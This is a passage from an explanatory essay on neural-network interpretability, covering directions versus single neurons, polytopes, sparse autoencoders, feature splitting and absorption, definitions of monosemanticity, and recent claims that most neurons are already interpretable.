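A less drastic reply is that directions, which are weighted combinations of units, carry the content. In the earlier rotated network, neither hidden unit responded only to cats, but the combination 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ was 1 for a cat and 0 for a car. Rotating the layer changes the weights in this combination, but some combination always tracks cats. Directions therefore avoid much of the arbitrariness that rotation exposed in single units.

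In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) give the usual case for replacing neurons with directions. Researchers can often find a combination of neurons that tracks one feature when no single neuron does. On this view, the direction of a layer's activity shows which feature is present, and the size of the activity shows how strongly. But they also raise two objections to this view.

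Directions can be polysemantic too. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. Black and colleagues imagine a neuron A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each has an activity of 1 for any of its triggers. The combination A + B is then 2 for a car wheel, but 1 for a cat ear or a dumbbell. A later unit that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) responds to the wheel but not to the cat ear or the dumbbell. This selectivity depends on the threshold as well as the direction. Even with the threshold, the unit would respond to a picture of a clock next to a dumbbell.

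The second objection is that making activity stronger can change what it leads to. Suppose a hidden activity h feeds two outputs:

cougar output = h

cheetah output = ReLU(3h − 4)

If h is 1, the outputs are 1 and 0, and the network classifies the input as a cougar. If h is 3, the outputs are 3 and 5, and the network classifies it as a cheetah, though only the size of the activity has changed. Black and colleagues saw the same change in InceptionV1 when they scaled up one layer's activity for a picture of a cougar.

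Black and colleagues propose using regions, which they call polytopes, instead of directions. Each ReLU unit divides the possible states of a layer into those that switch it on and those that don't. Two units can create four regions, one for each combination of on and off, and more units create many more. Within a polytope, the network computes only weighted sums plus constants, so a direction should keep its meaning, but it may mean something else in another polytope. In the example above, the boundary is at h = 4/3.

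In experiments on image classifiers and language models, Black and colleagues found that they could use polytopes to identify monosemantic regions where directions were polysemantic. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, and they concede that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions. To name polytopes, a researcher has to group similar ones and decide how similar two regions must be to have the same content.

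### How a sparse autoencoder works

Even two units have infinitely many directions, so researchers need some way to choose among them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from its learned list. Each item on the list, or learned feature, has a direction dᵢ of length 1 and an activity fᵢ, which the autoencoder calculates from the layer's activity x:

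fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

rebuilt activity = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, and cᵢ and b are constants. Training adjusts all of these, along with the directions, to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = (squared difference between x and the rebuilt activity) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours using few items, and λ sets its weight.

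U and W illustrate the effect of the penalty. Their activities are 8 and 0 for a cat, 7 and 9 for a car, and about 0 and 9 for a bicycle. If the list has only one item for U's direction and one for W's, the autoencoder needs 7 of the first and 9 of the second to rebuild the car, for a penalty of 16λ. If the list also has an item whose direction is 0.61 of U and 0.79 of W, the autoencoder can rebuild the car with 11.4 of that item alone, for a penalty of 11.4λ. Training therefore favours a separate item for cars, which gives three learned features from two units.

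The autoencoder could calculate the cat item's activity as ReLU(U − W) and the car item's as 1.9 × ReLU(U + W − 10). Apart from the factor of 1.9, these are the sums that the two detectors in the previous section use. So the autoencoder finds one item for cats and another for cars, even though U responds to both.

Replacing the neuron with a direction or a learned feature does not show which activations are mistakes. The cat item still has an activity of 3 for a fox. A picture of a cat next to a bicycle would bring U to about 8 and W to 9. This would strongly activate the car item, and the network's own car detector would also respond.

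### A learned feature for Arabic script

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

They had first tried to prevent such mixtures by training models in which few neurons could be active at once, but this didn't produce neurons that were easy to interpret. They explain why with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose the text always has one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three words in the rest. Its average prediction error, measured by the usual logarithmic loss, is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always guesses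 between two words, and its error is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two things. (In the later experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, limiting how many neurons were active did make them easier to interpret.)

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and trained autoencoders on its activity, with lists of between 512 and 131,072 items. They looked most closely at a list of 4,096, and one of its learned features seemed to stand for Arabic script. They tested this in several ways:

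- Specificity: Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of those that activated the feature. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activity was above 5.
- Sensitivity: the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a score for how likely the text was to be Arabic script. It missed some cases, such as the prefix "al-", but another learned feature was active for those.
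- Effect on outputs: setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Holding it at its highest observed value after the numbers 1 to 10 made the model continue in Arabic script.
- Comparison with neurons: among the 20 passages that most activated each neuron, they found Arabic script for only one neuron, and only in one passage. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

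They also trained a second model from different random weights and found a learned feature in it whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first feature.

Arabic script is so rare that the 81% specificity result implies the feature was over 3,000 times as likely to be active for an Arabic token as for any other. The effects on outputs are also good evidence, because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activity, not on what the rest of the model did with it. Together, the tests are much better evidence than a list of top passages would be.

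However, Bricken and colleagues chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to define. Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, specifies which characters are Arabic script, so they could check millions of tokens automatically. They note that a similar test for text about fantasy games would be much harder to design. They also don't determine why the feature activates weakly on other text. These activations might be errors, or the feature might represent something slightly broader than Arabic script.

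### Splitting and absorption

A larger autoencoder often learns several features where a smaller one learned one, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, that became three features in a larger autoencoder. One responded to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

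Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one learned feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They don't regard this as a problem in itself, since whether one feature or two is more useful may depend on the purpose. But it means the method doesn't determine what counts as one thing, which Plaut and McClelland also couldn't determine for toast.

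Chanin and colleagues were more concerned about a related effect they call absorption. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one learned feature was active for most tokens that start with "s", but not for "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's tendency to give "S" as the word's first letter. When they first took out only the "starts with S" component, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

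This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have directions at right angles, each present with a strength of 1. Using both items adds 2λ to the penalty. A single item that points halfway between them rebuilds the same activity at a strength of 1.41, which adds only 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower penalty by merging the general feature into the specific one and leaving the general item off. The same kind of reduction favoured a separate item for cars.

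Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, more general one, the autoencoder's item for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. They found this absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

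After absorption, an accurate name for a learned feature may need an "except", as in "starts with S, except 'short'", much as the name of a polysemantic neuron may need an "or". We could also keep the simpler name and say that the feature fails to detect "short". The language model itself can spell the word, so this failure comes from how the autoencoder divides up the model's activity. A learned feature therefore need not correspond to anything the model uses as a unit.

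### Lists that disagree

If longer lists only divided the same things more finely, we might get a complete list of basic items by making the list long enough. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly on GPT-2 Small, using eight lists of 768 to 98,304 items.

The first test of whether short lists leave anything out was to add features from a list of 1,536 to a list of 768, one at a time. Features that resembled one already on the short list usually made the reconstruction worse, because the sum then included the same thing twice. Features with no close match, such as one that was active for the phrase "make sure", usually improved it, so the short list had been missing something.

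Next, they tested whether the items on a long list are basic or can be broken into simpler parts. They trained another sparse autoencoder to rebuild the directions of the list's 49,152 items from a few parts each. It rebuilt the item for Albert Einstein from parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German, and words that start with a capital "E". A language model that saw descriptions of an item's parts chose the right item from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the items that an ordinary sparse autoencoder learned when its list was about as short as the list of parts.

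Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures that combine one of three colours with one of three shapes. Describing a picture takes two features if there are six to choose from, such as "blue" and "square", but only one if there are nine, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, although they carry no more information than the six.

These results show that short lists are incomplete. They are weaker evidence that Einstein is not a basic item for GPT-2, because the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Many famous scientists were German, so the other 45% may include what makes the item specific to Einstein. Still, the penalty would produce composite items either way, so finding one on the list is little evidence that the network treats it as a single thing. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single list size gives a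 complete set of basic items, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task.

More recent work suggests that some learned features are more trustworthy than others. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, and found that more stable learned features were generally more monosemantic, with a correlation of 0.71. It also found that combinations of learned features matched meanings considerably better than the best single feature did. As with neurons, a researcher who looks at learned features one at a time may miss content that several of them represent together.

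### What makes a unit monosemantic?

The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that much work with sparse autoencoders assumes each learned feature will have a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. It calls this the monosemanticity assumption. The 2026 paper *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers don't agree on what "monosemantic" means, and lists five criteria they use. U meets some of them and not others:

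| Criterion | Does U meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is active for a coherent set of inputs | Only if cats and car fronts have something in common |
| It reliably detects a particular concept | Not "cat", but "cat or car" fairly well |
| Its behaviour has a short description | Yes: "active for cats and car fronts" |
| It has a single causal role | Yes in the first network, where only the cat detector reads it; debatable in the second |
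| It can't be divided into smaller components | No, if an autoencoder's items for cats and cars count as components |

According to the paper, some criteria in use are only inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that a description can predict a learned feature's activity well without proving that the feature is monosemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* holds that only two conditions define the term:

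1. The unit corresponds to a single causally relevant variable in the network's computation.
2. Dividing it further doesn't improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

In the first network, U affects only the cat detector, which computes ReLU(U − W). We can explain the detector's output with one variable for U and another for wheels, and dividing U into a cat part and a car part adds nothing to the explanation. U therefore counts as monosemantic. But the conditions determine only how many contents U has, so they don't show whether its one content is "cat" or "cat or car".

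In the second network, if U stands for "cat or car", the cat detector is active when U is active and there are no wheels, and the car detector is active when U is active and there are wheels. This explains both detectors with a single variable for U. Dividing U further adds little, since its activity is nearly the same for cats and cars. So U is monosemantic here too, although most researchers would call it a typical polysemantic unit.

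The conditions as stated allow "cat or car" as a variable, and the network can compute with it, though someone could object that it isn't a proper variable. Whether U meets the conditions depends on what we want to explain. To explain how training produced U's weights, we would have to mention cats and cars separately, because each affected different weights. Dividing U would then improve the explanation, so U would fail the second condition.

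The conditions do distinguish U from h₁ in the rotated network. There, the cat output is 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, and neither term makes much sense by itself. If we divide the hidden activity into a part for cats and a part for cars, the explanation is simpler, because the cat output just copies the cat part. So h₁ is polysemantic, even though its response profile looks much like U's.

They also make feature splitting less puzzling, because two lists of features can both be right at different levels of detail. One item for "starts with L" is enough to explain how a model spells words, but explaining how it capitalises them takes two, one for uppercase and one for lowercase.

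### From learned features back to neurons

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but the method no longer looks likely to produce a final list of a network's contents. Besides splitting and absorption, the problems Barez and colleagues list include items that are never active, duplicate items, and items that change when training starts from different random weights.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating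 why a model misbehaved and monitoring reasoning that the model doesn't put into words. These decisions are evidence that complete accounts of networks are hard to produce, but they don't show that neurons or directions lack contents.

Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons directly. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the early evidence for superposition was misread. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original study of InceptionV1, now thinks the network's late layers were confusing because of flaws in its design and in the tools used to examine it. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, and judged at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated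 things.

Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these have one main job, often with small related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron in their small model.

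*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes other work that points the same way, by Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. It reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and that most neurons were active in only one context, for one reason. It adds that nobody outside the leading AI companies can check whether this holds for their unpublished designs.

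These findings seriously challenge the view that single neurons are the wrong units to study. If most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata estimates, units like U may be unusual in current models. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It could have one broad content, several related contents, or one content and some erroneous responses.

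Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" are unrelated. The neuron's history explains why it responds to both, but we still have to decide whether it now represents the letters, the phrase or both.
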